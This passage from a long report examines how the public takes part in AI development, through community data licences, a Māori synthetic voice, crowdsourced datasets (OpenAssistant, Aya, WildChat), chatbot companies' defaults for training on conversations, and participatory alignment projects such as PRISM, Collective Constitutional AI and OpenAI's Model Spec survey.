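The African licences set most of their terms in advance, so a student in Nairobi can start work without waiting for a small team to read her request. But fixed categories can put people in the wrong group. A Californian company might get the easier terms by working through a Kenyan partner, while a Māori broadcaster would probably face the stricter terms of Nwulite Obodo because New Zealand is a rich country. Te Hiku avoids both mistakes by deciding case by case, but this takes more work and leaves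 applicants less certain of the outcome.

### Control of the trained model

All these licences start with data, but a developer who has finished training may never need the data again. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) argues that several creative projects have established consent to training, but contributors still have little say over the resulting model.

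Their main example is the Choral Data Trust, which the Serpentine, a London gallery, set up for *The Call*, an exhibition by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst. Fifteen British choirs recorded songs specifically to train AI. The project appointed a data steward and worked out rules with lawyers, and outside partners then trained models on the recordings. The choirs agreed to all this, but they do not decide who may adapt the models, on what terms they are shared or what happens to them after the exhibition.

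Suppose an advertiser later wants the model to sing a jingle. The choirs could refuse to let anyone else use their recordings, but the advertiser would need only the model. Unless the original agreement covered new uses, whoever held the model could allow the jingle.

Perry and colleagues are right about this gap, but "established" overstates how common consent is, since it exists in only a handful of projects. They suggest that CC Signals could help, because contributors can use it to ask for the resulting model to be open. But openness can weaken contributors' control. If the choirs' model were free to download, the advertiser could use it without asking anyone's permission.

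Te Hiku, which the paper does not discuss, has largely closed the gap by training its own models. Its staff decide when a model is ready and who may use it, and they answer to the five iwi. The 2,500 people who recorded sentences have no vote, but they do not depend on a distant company to keep its promises. The choirs could get some of this power by holding the model jointly and licensing it for one exhibition at a time.

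A University of Waikato project is trying to give a model to three iwi. Te Taka Keegan, a professor there, and Kingsley Eng, then a master's student, built a synthetic voice that speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. It is the first to do so, according to the university's *A voice for the future* (2025). Keegan told 1News in *What is real?* (2025) that the project supports Te Hiku's work and gives each iwi a way to provide its own tools.

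The voice belongs to Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher whom the project paid for her work. She recorded seven hours and 45 minutes of speech. The developers first converted text into symbols for its sounds, which helped the model learn vowel length, the difference between *keke* (cake) and *kēkē* (armpit). They chose Piper, an open-source system that can run on a local computer without sending anything to a company.

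The finished voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. The team asked 68 fluent speakers, some of them Katipa's relatives, to tell recordings of her from synthetic speech. They were right 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Control of such a convincing voice matters because anyone with the model can make her appear to say anything, not just replay what she recorded.

Keegan says the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property rules. From a Māori perspective, it belongs to the collective because her ancestors handed it down to her. In May 2026 Keegan was therefore discussing guardianship with her three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, instead of releasing the model publicly. The iwi would still need to decide what happens if they disagree, or if Katipa objects to a use that all three approve. She should have a veto, given what the model can do in her name.

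Guardians also need somewhere to run the model. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, donated hosting and computing for a year, after which someone will have to pay for them. Te Hiku faces the same problem on a larger scale because its language platform relies on a seven-year government grant that began in 2020.

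## OpenAssistant, Aya and WildChat, where people supply the examples

Te Hiku needed recordings for its speech recogniser, whereas chatbot developers need demonstration data, which consists of prompts and good answers to them. Three public projects asked people for help. Volunteers for OpenAssistant wrote both sides of practice conversations and ranked the replies (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, *OpenAssistant Conversations*, 2023). For Aya, speakers of 65 languages wrote and edited prompts and answers (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, *Aya Dataset*, 2024). For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave people free use of a chatbot in return for permission to publish their conversations.

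| | OpenAssistant | Aya | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Over 13,500 volunteers | 2,997 registered users | 204,736 internet addresses |
| Items | 161,443 messages | 204,114 prompts with answers | 1,039,785 conversations |
| Languages | 35 | 65 | 68 |
| Who wrote the answers | Volunteers | Volunteers | OpenAI's models |
| Who checked them | Volunteers and moderators | Other speakers of the language | Software, for personal details only |

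### OpenAssistant's branching conversations

LAION, the nonprofit that the photographer Robert Kneschke sued over an image dataset, ran OpenAssistant through a public website. The site divided each conversation into small tasks, so a volunteer who left after five minutes had still contributed something usable:

1. Someone writes an opening prompt, and others rate it and check it for spam.
2. A lottery picks which prompts to continue, because writing prompts was so popular.
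3. Several volunteers each write a reply, playing the assistant.
4. Others rate the replies and rank them from best to worst.
5. Someone plays the user again and responds to a reply, and the cycle repeats.

OpenAssistant's conversations form trees, because one prompt can receive several replies and each reply can lead to a different continuation. Volunteers completed 10,968 trees, while another 52,159 opening prompts were still waiting in the prompt lottery.

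Several people ranked each set of replies, and software merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. For every pair of replies, it counts how many people preferred each one. It then accepts the results from the largest majority to the smallest, skipping any that contradicts those it has already accepted. Imagine nine volunteers ranking replies A, B and C:

| Volunteers | Their order |
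|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B |

Seven of the nine prefer B to C, six prefer A to B, and five prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The method accepts the first two results and drops the third, which gives the final order A, B, C. A developer who trains on this merged order cannot tell from it that five of the nine preferred C to A.

OpenAssistant's organisers wrote guidelines that required volunteers playing the assistant to check their facts and, if asked for an opinion, give at least two common viewpoints. Rankers had to set aside their personal beliefs and rank an admission of ignorance above a wrong answer. The rankings therefore reflect how well replies followed the guidelines more than what the volunteers liked. Volunteers could propose changes to the guidelines on GitHub, an opportunity few paid raters have.

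If several users marked a message as spam, the site removed it. Moderators reviewed other complaints and banned people who pasted in ChatGPT's answers. They also searched for giveaways such as "as a large language model", though Kilcher and colleagues accept that some chatbot text probably got through.

In a survey of contributors, 89.1% of respondents were male, and the median age was 26. Only 270 people answered, about 2% of the volunteers, and the organisers had recruited them through the project's chat server. The true share of men could differ a good deal, but the contributors were clearly predominantly male. Zhao and colleagues found that 56% of messages were in English, 18% in Spanish and 10% in Russian. The organisers credit the Spanish share to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning. A few heavy users wrote a large part of the corpus.

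Training on these conversations changed models' scores on general tests only slightly. The average score of Falcon 40B, an open model from Abu Dhabi, rose from 72.3 to 74.0, while that of the smaller Pythia 12B fell from 60.33 to 60.28. Such tests mostly measure what a model learned in pretraining, so they are a poor measure of how well it converses. In a ranking of chat replies, the same Falcon model scored 1192 to ChatGPT's 1110, but on a programming test it scored 9% to ChatGPT's 72%.

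Adding the volunteers' rankings to the training did not consistently improve results. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this was because the volunteers had ranked replies written by people. A model may learn more from judgements of its own replies, which contain the mistakes it makes.

### Aya's volunteers and the languages with one writer

Cohere For AI, the research lab of the Canadian company Cohere, ran Aya for about a year. Volunteers could write a new prompt and answer, edit an existing pair, or rate other people's work. The organisers loaded the site with about a million machine-translated pairs to edit, but the final dataset contains only 7,757 corrected translations, compared with 138,844 pairs that volunteers wrote from scratch. One Igbo speaker, for example, explained how Igbo people celebrate the new yam festival, a subject that a translated American dataset would be unlikely to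 cover.

Aya's organisers decided which languages to support, starting from the 101 covered by an existing Google model. A language needed at least 50 contributions to enter the dataset. Wolof, spoken mainly in Senegal, was not on the original list but qualified because its speakers contributed enough.

Speakers of the same language reviewed each other's work, and their ratings counted towards a public score. The organisers introduced this score halfway through and encouraged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Answers became longer, which helps a model that would otherwise reply in single words but may also teach it to ramble. In one Portuguese example, the question is what the capital of Bahia is, and the answer gives Salvador, its founding date and a note on its colonial architecture.

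Reviewers did not always catch contributors' misunderstandings. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic, using an extract from a text as the prompt and the rest of the passage as the answer, with no question or instruction.

About 68% of registered users were men and 28.5% women. The work was also concentrated in a few hands, as with recorded speech on Common Voice:

- The median language had 15 contributors.
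- In 12 languages, five people or fewer supplied everything.
- In Zulu and Sindhi, one person did all the writing and editing.
- Malagasy had the most pairs, 14,597, and Kurdish the fewest, 79.

Zulu and Sindhi each have more than ten million speakers. A developer who trained a chatbot only on this dataset would teach it one person's idea of a good answer in each language, with no second speaker to remove that person's errors or opinions.

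Aya 101, the first model trained on this work, beat two earlier multilingual models, mT0 and BLOOMZ, on most of its developers' tests. But the volunteers' pairs were a small part of the available training data. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that 18.9 million examples came from templates, which are contributor-written instructions that software combined with records from existing datasets. That is about 93 times the number of pairs in the Aya Dataset, so the model's scores do not show how much the hand-written answers helped.

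### What WildChat's users exchanged for free access

WildChat required much less of its contributors. Between April 2023 and May 2024, anyone could use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 without an account through a page on Hugging Face. Users first had to accept an agreement covering research, product development and publication, then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish or share their data. The researchers paid OpenAI for the models, and at one point suspended GPT-4 for months because their budget ran short.

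This consent is clearer than most in AI training, since nobody could start chatting without seeing the word "published". But it covers only the user, so someone who pasted in a colleague's email to get help with a reply also gave away the colleague's words. Software removed names, phone numbers and similar details, and Zhao and colleagues list ten of the corpus's 68 languages as ones it handled. They also replaced IP addresses with codes, though they concede that researchers might still link one person's conversations.

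Zhao and colleagues caution that most WildChat users probably came from the IT community, which could make coding questions unusually common. Even so, in a sample of English conversations, 62% were for creative or other writing help and only 7% for coding. Ten percent of users' messages were flagged as toxic by at least one of two automated detectors, and most of the messages that OpenAI's detector flagged were sexual. Anonymity probably encouraged such messages.

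Free access also attracts users who are not conversing. The later WildChat-4.8M release, which runs to July 2025, has huge spikes in daily traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of these spikes.

The researchers trained a small Llama 2 model on part of WildChat and had GPT-4 grade its answers out of 10:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
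| WildLlama, trained on WildChat | 6.35 |
| Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own version | 6.26 |
| Vicuna, trained on chats that users had shared online | 6.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.94 |
| GPT-4 | 8.99 |

The three small models differ only slightly, and in direct comparisons WildLlama lost to Llama 2 Chat more often than it won. WildChat's users supplied realistic questions, but OpenAI's models generated the answers WildLlama imitated.

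### What companies do with ordinary conversations

OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that rate, ChatGPT receives as many prompts in 90 seconds as WildChat collected in nearly 13 months. OpenAI does not train on all of them, but their volume explains why companies rely so little on volunteers for examples of what people ask.

Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reports that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default. Google's Gemini is among them, according to Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026), while Meta's rules depend on the country. These are the terms for personal accounts in late 2026, except that the retention periods for Google and Meta come from terms they published in 2025:

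| Company | Default | How to refuse | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trains unless the user opts out; new users see the choice at sign-up | Turn off "Help Improve our AI models", or use incognito chats | Up to 5 years if it may train on them; otherwise up to 30 days after the user deletes them |
| OpenAI | Trains | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", ask through the privacy portal, or use temporary chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
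| Google | Trains | Turn off saved activity, or use temporary chats | 18 months by default; up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen them |
| Meta | Varies by country | People in the EU can object | No fixed period |

Opting out does not undo earlier training. In *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Anthropic promises to leave stored chats out of future training, but not to remove them from models it has already trained or started training. OpenAI promises only not to use new conversations. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, voice chats and its coding agent, Codex, have separate opt-out settings.

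Anthropic and OpenAI may both train on some conversations from people who refuse to have their data used for training. Anthropic may train its safety systems on conversations that its software flags as possible violations. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, it keeps those conversations for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven years. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work. OpenAI can also keep a chat that a user deletes if it has already removed the link to the user's account, or for security or legal reasons.

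### Ratings, stored chats and published datasets

Rating a single reply can allow a company to train on the whole conversation. Suppose the beekeeper has turned off training and asks ChatGPT about a parasite in her hives, mentioning that her neighbour uses an illegal pesticide. If she gives one reply a thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including what she wrote about her neighbour. Anthropic also stores the entire conversation after a rating, for up to five years, and may train on it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, it first removes the link to the user's account, but that would not remove what the beekeeper wrote about her neighbour.

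If she leaves training on but never clicks the button, the company has her conversation without her rating of it. It can still learn from her follow-up questions or complaints, or keep her question and have a model write a better answer. Normally, only the company and its contractors can read the chat, and she can delete it before training begins.

If she had asked the same question on WildChat, anyone could have downloaded it, and she could not have recalled their copies. But publishing a dataset also lets outsiders study it, as in WildChat and *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, and lets small developers train on it. A private store of conversations protects her better from strangers, but only the company benefits from what she taught it.

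### Whether a default counts as participation

The companies say that this training serves their users. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that conversations make its models more accurate, safer and better at solving people's problems. Anthropic gave similar reasons in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), when it began asking for consumers' chats. It expected the chats to improve Claude's coding and reasoning, and to help its safety systems flag fewer harmless conversations.

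A better argument for training by default, which neither company makes in these documents, is that it includes people who would never join an AI project. OpenAssistant's survey suggests that volunteers are unusual people, and a chatbot that learned only from people who opted in might serve everyone else badly. But a company could also recruit and pay a balanced sample of people, as the AfriVoices-KE project tried to do with speech in Kenya.

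Critics object to how the companies obtain agreement. Anthropic described its 2025 change as giving users a choice, but its previous policy already let people opt in. Wheeler (2025) points out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that the change made training the default. The policy clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, allows training "unless you opt out". Existing users had to choose by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude, but in the pop-up where they chose, the switch allowing training was already on.

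The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, complains that OpenAI's controls are in two places. It also cites users who say the training switch turned back on after an app update or a change of subscription plan. Those reports are unverified, and OpenAI says it respects opt-outs.

By default, both companies exclude data from business customers, who are the most likely to have lawyers. The companies evidently know how to run a service on an opt-in basis.

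The help pages do not include the number of people who refuse, and even a low number would be hard to interpret. In a 2003 experiment on organ donation, the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein found that 42% of people agreed to donate when they had to opt in and 82% when they had to opt out. With no default, 79% agreed, so the opt-out result was close to what people chose when they had to decide. Chatbot training could easily be different, because many people in Loakman and Lin's survey objected to training without explicit consent, though that question was about copyrighted public data, not private chats. A company could find out by asking its users to choose, with neither answer preselected.

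A user who leaves the default setting unchanged contributes her chats, but this is weak evidence that she consents, and it gives her no part in any decision. Even someone who gladly agrees cannot choose what the company teaches the model with her chats, or see the guidelines its raters follow. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that most users have little influence over how developers design these systems. OpenAssistant's volunteers could at least read the rules and propose changes.

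### How far synthetic examples have replaced volunteers

OpenAssistant stopped collecting conversations in 2023, and models now generate most of the demonstration data in published training mixes. NVIDIA reported in June 2024 that over 98% of the post-training data for its Nemotron-4 340B model was synthetic, with people supplying only about 20,000 examples. Cohere's later Aya models relied heavily on answers from other models.

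The Allen Institute's Tülu 3, released in November 2024, still used data from all three projects. Of its 939,344 demonstration examples, Aya supplied 100,000 and OpenAssistant 7,132, together about 11%. WildChat supplied another 100,000, with answers by GPT-4, and models also wrote most of the rest. Nobody has measured how the volunteers' share has changed across the industry, because the leading companies do not publish their data mixes. These companies also pay doctors, programmers and other specialists to write examples, so paid experts as well as models have partly replaced volunteers.

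Models have replaced people as writers of answers more than as writers of questions. A model can produce a competent reply in seconds, but it lacks the practical experience that leads people to ask particular questions, such as a beekeeper's work with hives. Researchers have therefore reused the questions from WildChat's users and collected new answers from dozens of models.

Synthetic answers are also only as good as the model that writes them. In English, a model's answers are now usually better than those of a volunteer who has ten minutes. But when a model writes a language badly, the next model trained on its answers learns its errors, as it can from machine-translated Wikipedia articles. A second Sindhi speaker would therefore have added more to Aya than another thousand English speakers.

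Some researchers still want to open this work to the public. *Crowd-SFT* (Sotiropoulos, Thottungal Valapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing users into groups that each train a copy of a model. The copy closest to a target becomes the starting point for the next round, and users earn points according to how well their group's copy does. The team tested the scheme only in simulation, using film preferences in place of people's views. The target was the taste of one randomly chosen user, whom the team called the expert. The other users could earn points for moving the model towards that taste, but had no say in choosing the target.

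## PRISM and public constitutions, where people judge model behaviour

Developers also ask people to judge what a model has written. Some compare answers, as OpenAssistant's volunteers did by ranking replies, and others vote on rules for the model to follow. Between 2023 and 2025, four projects gave this work to larger or more varied groups than the contractors who usually do it: PRISM, Meta's Community Alignment, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's collective alignment survey.

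### How a choice between answers changes a model

Developers usually use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers by how much people would prefer them. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before this training.

A reward model can score millions of answers that nobody has read, so a few thousand people can influence every reply a chatbot gives. But it normally gives an answer the same score whoever is asking, which is a problem when people want different things. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. Here are some invented figures for 100 raters:

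| Group | Choose the secular reply | Choose the religious reply | Fitted lead of the secular reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (60 people) | 54 | 6 | 2.2 |
| B (40 people) | 4 | 36 | −2.2 |
| Everyone | 58 | 42 | 0.32 |

The lead is the difference between the two replies' scores. Under the usual formula for preference data, it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes, which is ln(58/42), or 0.32, when everyone's votes are pooled. Pooling turns the two groups' strong and opposite preferences into one weak preference for the secular reply.

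Training then magnifies that weak preference. If the original model gave each reply half the time and the penalty has strength β, the odds of a secular reply after training are e^(0.32/β) to 1. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds are about 25 to 1, so the model gives the secular reply 96% of the time. Members of group A get the reply they prefer 87% of the time, and members of group B get theirs 13% of the time. If the developer had recruited 40 people from A and 60 from B, the model would have given the religious reply 96% of the time. Methods that skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices have the same problem.

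Some disagreement disappears even earlier, when data is labelled. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling and found that researchers often treat disagreement as noise and remove it by majority vote. They also describe workers who give the answer they think the client wants, because an honest but unusual one could cost them money. Ziems and colleagues point out that the client often decides which values count in the first place.

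### PRISM and the choice of raters

PRISM was designed to record who preferred what. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, using Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They matched a sample of 300 people in the United States and another 300 in Britain to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries so that Europeans would not dominate the rest of the sample. Participants had to speak English, and the sample as a whole was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

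Participants first filled in a survey about their background and values, and wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave. They then held about six conversations each: two on anything they liked, two on something important to them and two on something people in their community would disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The best-rated model continued the conversation. In the published data, a code links each rating to the rater's survey answers but not to a name.

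The ranking of the 21 models depended on who was rating them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Some of this movement is probably chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 participants, the top ten models were nearly tied. Groups also talked about different subjects, with older people bringing up elections more often, for example, so a group may have preferred a model partly because it was best on the subjects that group favoured. But people also disagreed when they asked the same question, such as whether God exists.

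The team then tested what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everybody. They drew panels at random, gave each panel its highest-rated model, and checked how the rest of the American sample had rated that model. Larger panels usually chose better than smaller ones, and panels of men chose worse for everyone else. Panels of 100 white people tended to choose better for the whole sample than representative panels of the same size, but worse for people who weren't white. This is the problem in the table above, where a panel drawn only from the majority is good at finding the majority's favourite, which raises the average rating across the whole population even if the minority is worse off.

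No choice of panel could have pleased everyone. Americans choosing between the most popular model and three random others would have picked it only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This is a good reason to doubt that any single model can suit a whole country, even though the models of 2023 are now obsolete. One alternative is to train models for individual users. *PRISM-X*, a 2026 follow-up, tests this with PRISM's data.

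### Preferences that the available answers hide

If raters see only secular replies, group B's preference never enters the data, however carefully the developer recruited the raters. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, found that this happens often.

Researchers first asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday prompts. The answers differed along two scales that political scientists use to compare values across countries. One runs from tradition and religion to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to individual freedom. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models' answers fell on the side of reason and individual freedom, and those answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

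People's scores clustered around the middle of both scales, so the other 59% didn't necessarily want traditional answers. The main analysis left out every case in which someone preferred an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model, so it may exaggerate how dissatisfied people were. The models leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

Asking a model for several answers to the same prompt barely helps, since the answers tend to express similar values. On average, a set of four included a traditional answer only 15% of the time. When the team asked for four responses "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

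The team also tested whether more varied answers make preferences easier to learn. They trained Llama models on PRISM's prompts to favour each end of the two scales, with GPT-4o picking the preferred answers. Training on PRISM's original answers had little effect, even though 21 models had written them. With deliberately varied answers from a single model, the trained models beat the untrained ones in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. This shows that variety makes a preference easier to learn. It doesn't show that people would like the resulting models, because GPT-4o both picked the answers and graded the results.

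Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Meta paid participants $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At least ten people compared replies to each of 2,582 prompts. PRISM's participants mostly wrote their own prompts, so it is harder to tell from PRISM whether an unusual choice is one person's taste or a common view. However, a model still selects the range of values that the replies represent, and raters cannot vote for a reply it didn't generate.

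### How about 1,000 Americans wrote a constitution

People can also write the rules for a model's behaviour instead of judging its answers. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers give a model a list of written principles, called a constitution, and the model judges answers against them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public supply the principles.

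The team recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. It excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced data problems. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Each had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the team's moderators kept 275.

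Most of the moderation was tidying, such as removing duplicates and nonsense. But the team also removed proposals that its training method could not implement, including one that the AI should report illegal activity. Removing that proposal was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but it would be harder to justify for an agent that can send email.

Software then placed people who had voted alike close together on a map and divided them into two groups, based only on their votes. A statement's score, called group-aware consensus, is the share of the first group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the second. These invented figures show the effect when group A is twice as large as group B:

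| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 60% | 87% | 0.60 |
| Second | 85% | 86% | 85% | 0.73 |

The first statement would have won an ordinary vote, but only the second would have passed the cut-off of about 0.72. The team chose this cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

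*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects group B but not smaller minorities within the groups. If a religious community made up 5% of each group and opposed a rule unanimously, the rule could still score 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90. The method also favours statements that hardly anyone would dispute. This may not have excluded many statements, since on the typical statement the shares agreeing and disagreeing were about 75 percentage points apart.

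### From the public's rules to a trained model

Team members merged similar statements by hand and rewrote them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." In training, a model writes two answers to a prompt that invites harmful behaviour, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle from the list. These choices then train a reward model, as a person's choices would. People still judged which answers were helpful.

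Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people, and it described good behaviour more often than bad.

The two models performed almost equally on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and raters found them about equally helpful. Their harmlessness scores differed by 22 points, but the paper labels that result inconsistently, so it is unclear which model did better. The ambiguity matters little, because a gap of that size means one model would win about 53% of comparisons.

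The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. It also answered disputed factual questions more often. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. Americans had asked for an impartial model, and it was impartial partly because it declined more often to give political opinions. Its answers on political opinions were also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal.

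The team trained only one model on each constitution, so some of these differences could be due to chance. They also had no direct way to measure whether a model followed its rules. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated how closely such models follow particular principles.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge example answers rather than its existing rules, the Model Spec. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and wrote three of the four answers to represent different opinions. All participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

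A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and especially often on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed most often over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model each used the disagreements to draft changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally.

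One change OpenAI adopted, on political writing, mainly clarified an existing permission. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the earlier rule already allowed "general persuasive political content". The version OpenAI (2025) published in October allows political content for a broad audience "regardless of the political topic", so a user can ask for a speech in favour of a named candidate.

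OpenAI rejected a request for more tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting, and postponed a request for erotica for consenting adults, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). The October rules give the example of a 41-year-old father who asks ChatGPT to change his mind about a candidate. ChatGPT is allowed to give him general arguments for the other side, but not arguments tailored to a man like him. If it did, anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. Participants who rank answers to a single prompt have little reason to consider that risk.

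OpenAI later changed its decision on erotica twice. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would soon be able to generate it (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). The company dropped the plan in March 2026. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) attributes this to worried investors and staff, and to software that misjudged users' ages more than 10% of the time. The survey had recorded what people wanted, but it doesn't seem to have determined either decision.

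### Disagreement in written criteria

OpenAI's participants also rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) publishes about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts. Some people wanted the model to take a clear position on whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, and others wanted it to give both sides. For a prompt about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model include Islamic context, and another was that it leave religion out.

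The team also published a shorter version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. For the prompt on basic income, it keeps the criterion about presenting both sides and omits the one about taking a clear position. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often favours the dominant views among participants. It is easier to use for testing a model, but it does not show that participants disagreed. The longer version shows what the minority wanted and why, which a reward model's single score cannot do.

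### Who made the final decision

None of these projects gave participants a binding vote. PRISM and Community Alignment are public datasets that any developer can use or ignore. Kirk and colleagues describe the participation as thin because the people who give feedback do not usually share in the profits. They add that asking people for feedback is not enough if nobody listens to it.

Anthropic decided what to do with the public constitution. The experimental model was not a product, but Anthropic added a principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, which it released in March 2024. The project therefore affected a widely used model, though Anthropic adopted only a small part of what the participants wrote. Anthropic's staff led the writing of the much longer constitution it published in January 2026.

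OpenAI reviewed the public's proposals internally before adopting any, and said it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules. It did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. The adopted wording probably reached deployed models, because OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a framework for training and evaluation. By Arnstein's standard, both companies consulted people but kept the power to decide.

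### When a model does the judging

Companies increasingly use models as judges, which are faster and cheaper than people. Meta needed 3,603 people for its 233,319 comparisons, whereas a developer with a list of rules can generate as many as it can afford to run. A company that wants a blunter chatbot has to write new guidelines for its human raters, collect new judgements and hope that the raters follow the guidelines. With an AI judge, it can change one sentence of its rules and apply it to every comparison, so influence moves from the raters to whoever writes the rules.

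Whoever trained the judge model also has some influence over the result. One of OpenAI's rules said that a model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which different judges could interpret differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its judge was trained on earlier human preference data, and that this probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Past raters may therefore still affect the result, but they have no way of knowing how.

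People often still check the labels, but this is a weaker role. Munir and colleagues report that people tend to confirm a plausible label from a machine, because disagreeing takes more effort. When a model produces millions of labels, people can check only a few.

The change benefits the public because, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues, outsiders can read and debate written principles much more easily than thousands of private choices by crowdworkers. Raters who followed a client's guidelines also had little independent power to lose. But a published rule reveals little about a model's behaviour unless outsiders can also test how the judge applies it.

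### The case for expert rules and for public ones

Experts can consider consequences that a survey doesn't show. A participant may sensibly prefer a persuasive letter to a bland one without knowing what would happen if a campaign sent a different letter to each of ten million voters. Some rules also depend on specialised knowledge, such as which laboratory instructions would help someone make a weapon. Somebody also has to decide what the model should do when two popular rules conflict. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts to the model and accept that resolving them needs much more human input.

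The case for public rules is that expertise does not settle questions of value. A doctor can know which symptoms are dangerous without knowing whether a frightened patient would rather have comfort or statistics first. Company staff may also overlook things that matter to other people. Anthropic's rules, for example, lacked a specific principle on accessibility for disabled people. OpenAI itself wrote in a 2026 study that choosing values for AI systems requires "societal deliberation and collective input". It had trained a model for the study on traits that it described as a starting point.

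*Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that the public agree on the aims and experts write rules to achieve them. In a trial on mental health, members of the public set the objectives and mental health professionals turned them into detailed rules. This works well when people share an aim and differ only in what they know about reaching it.

Tailored political persuasion is harder to divide this way, because people may disagree about whether to accept the risk even after experts have explained it. OpenAI could have described the danger of mass manipulation to its participants and asked them to rank the answers again. If most had still wanted tailored arguments, the company would at least have known that it was overruling an informed preference.

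## What filters and censorship remove from a corpus

A model cannot learn from a page that is not in its corpus. Developers filter out some pages, and governments keep others off the web or crowd them out. Audits can identify the missing pages, but measuring how their absence affects a model requires comparing models.

### The word list behind C4

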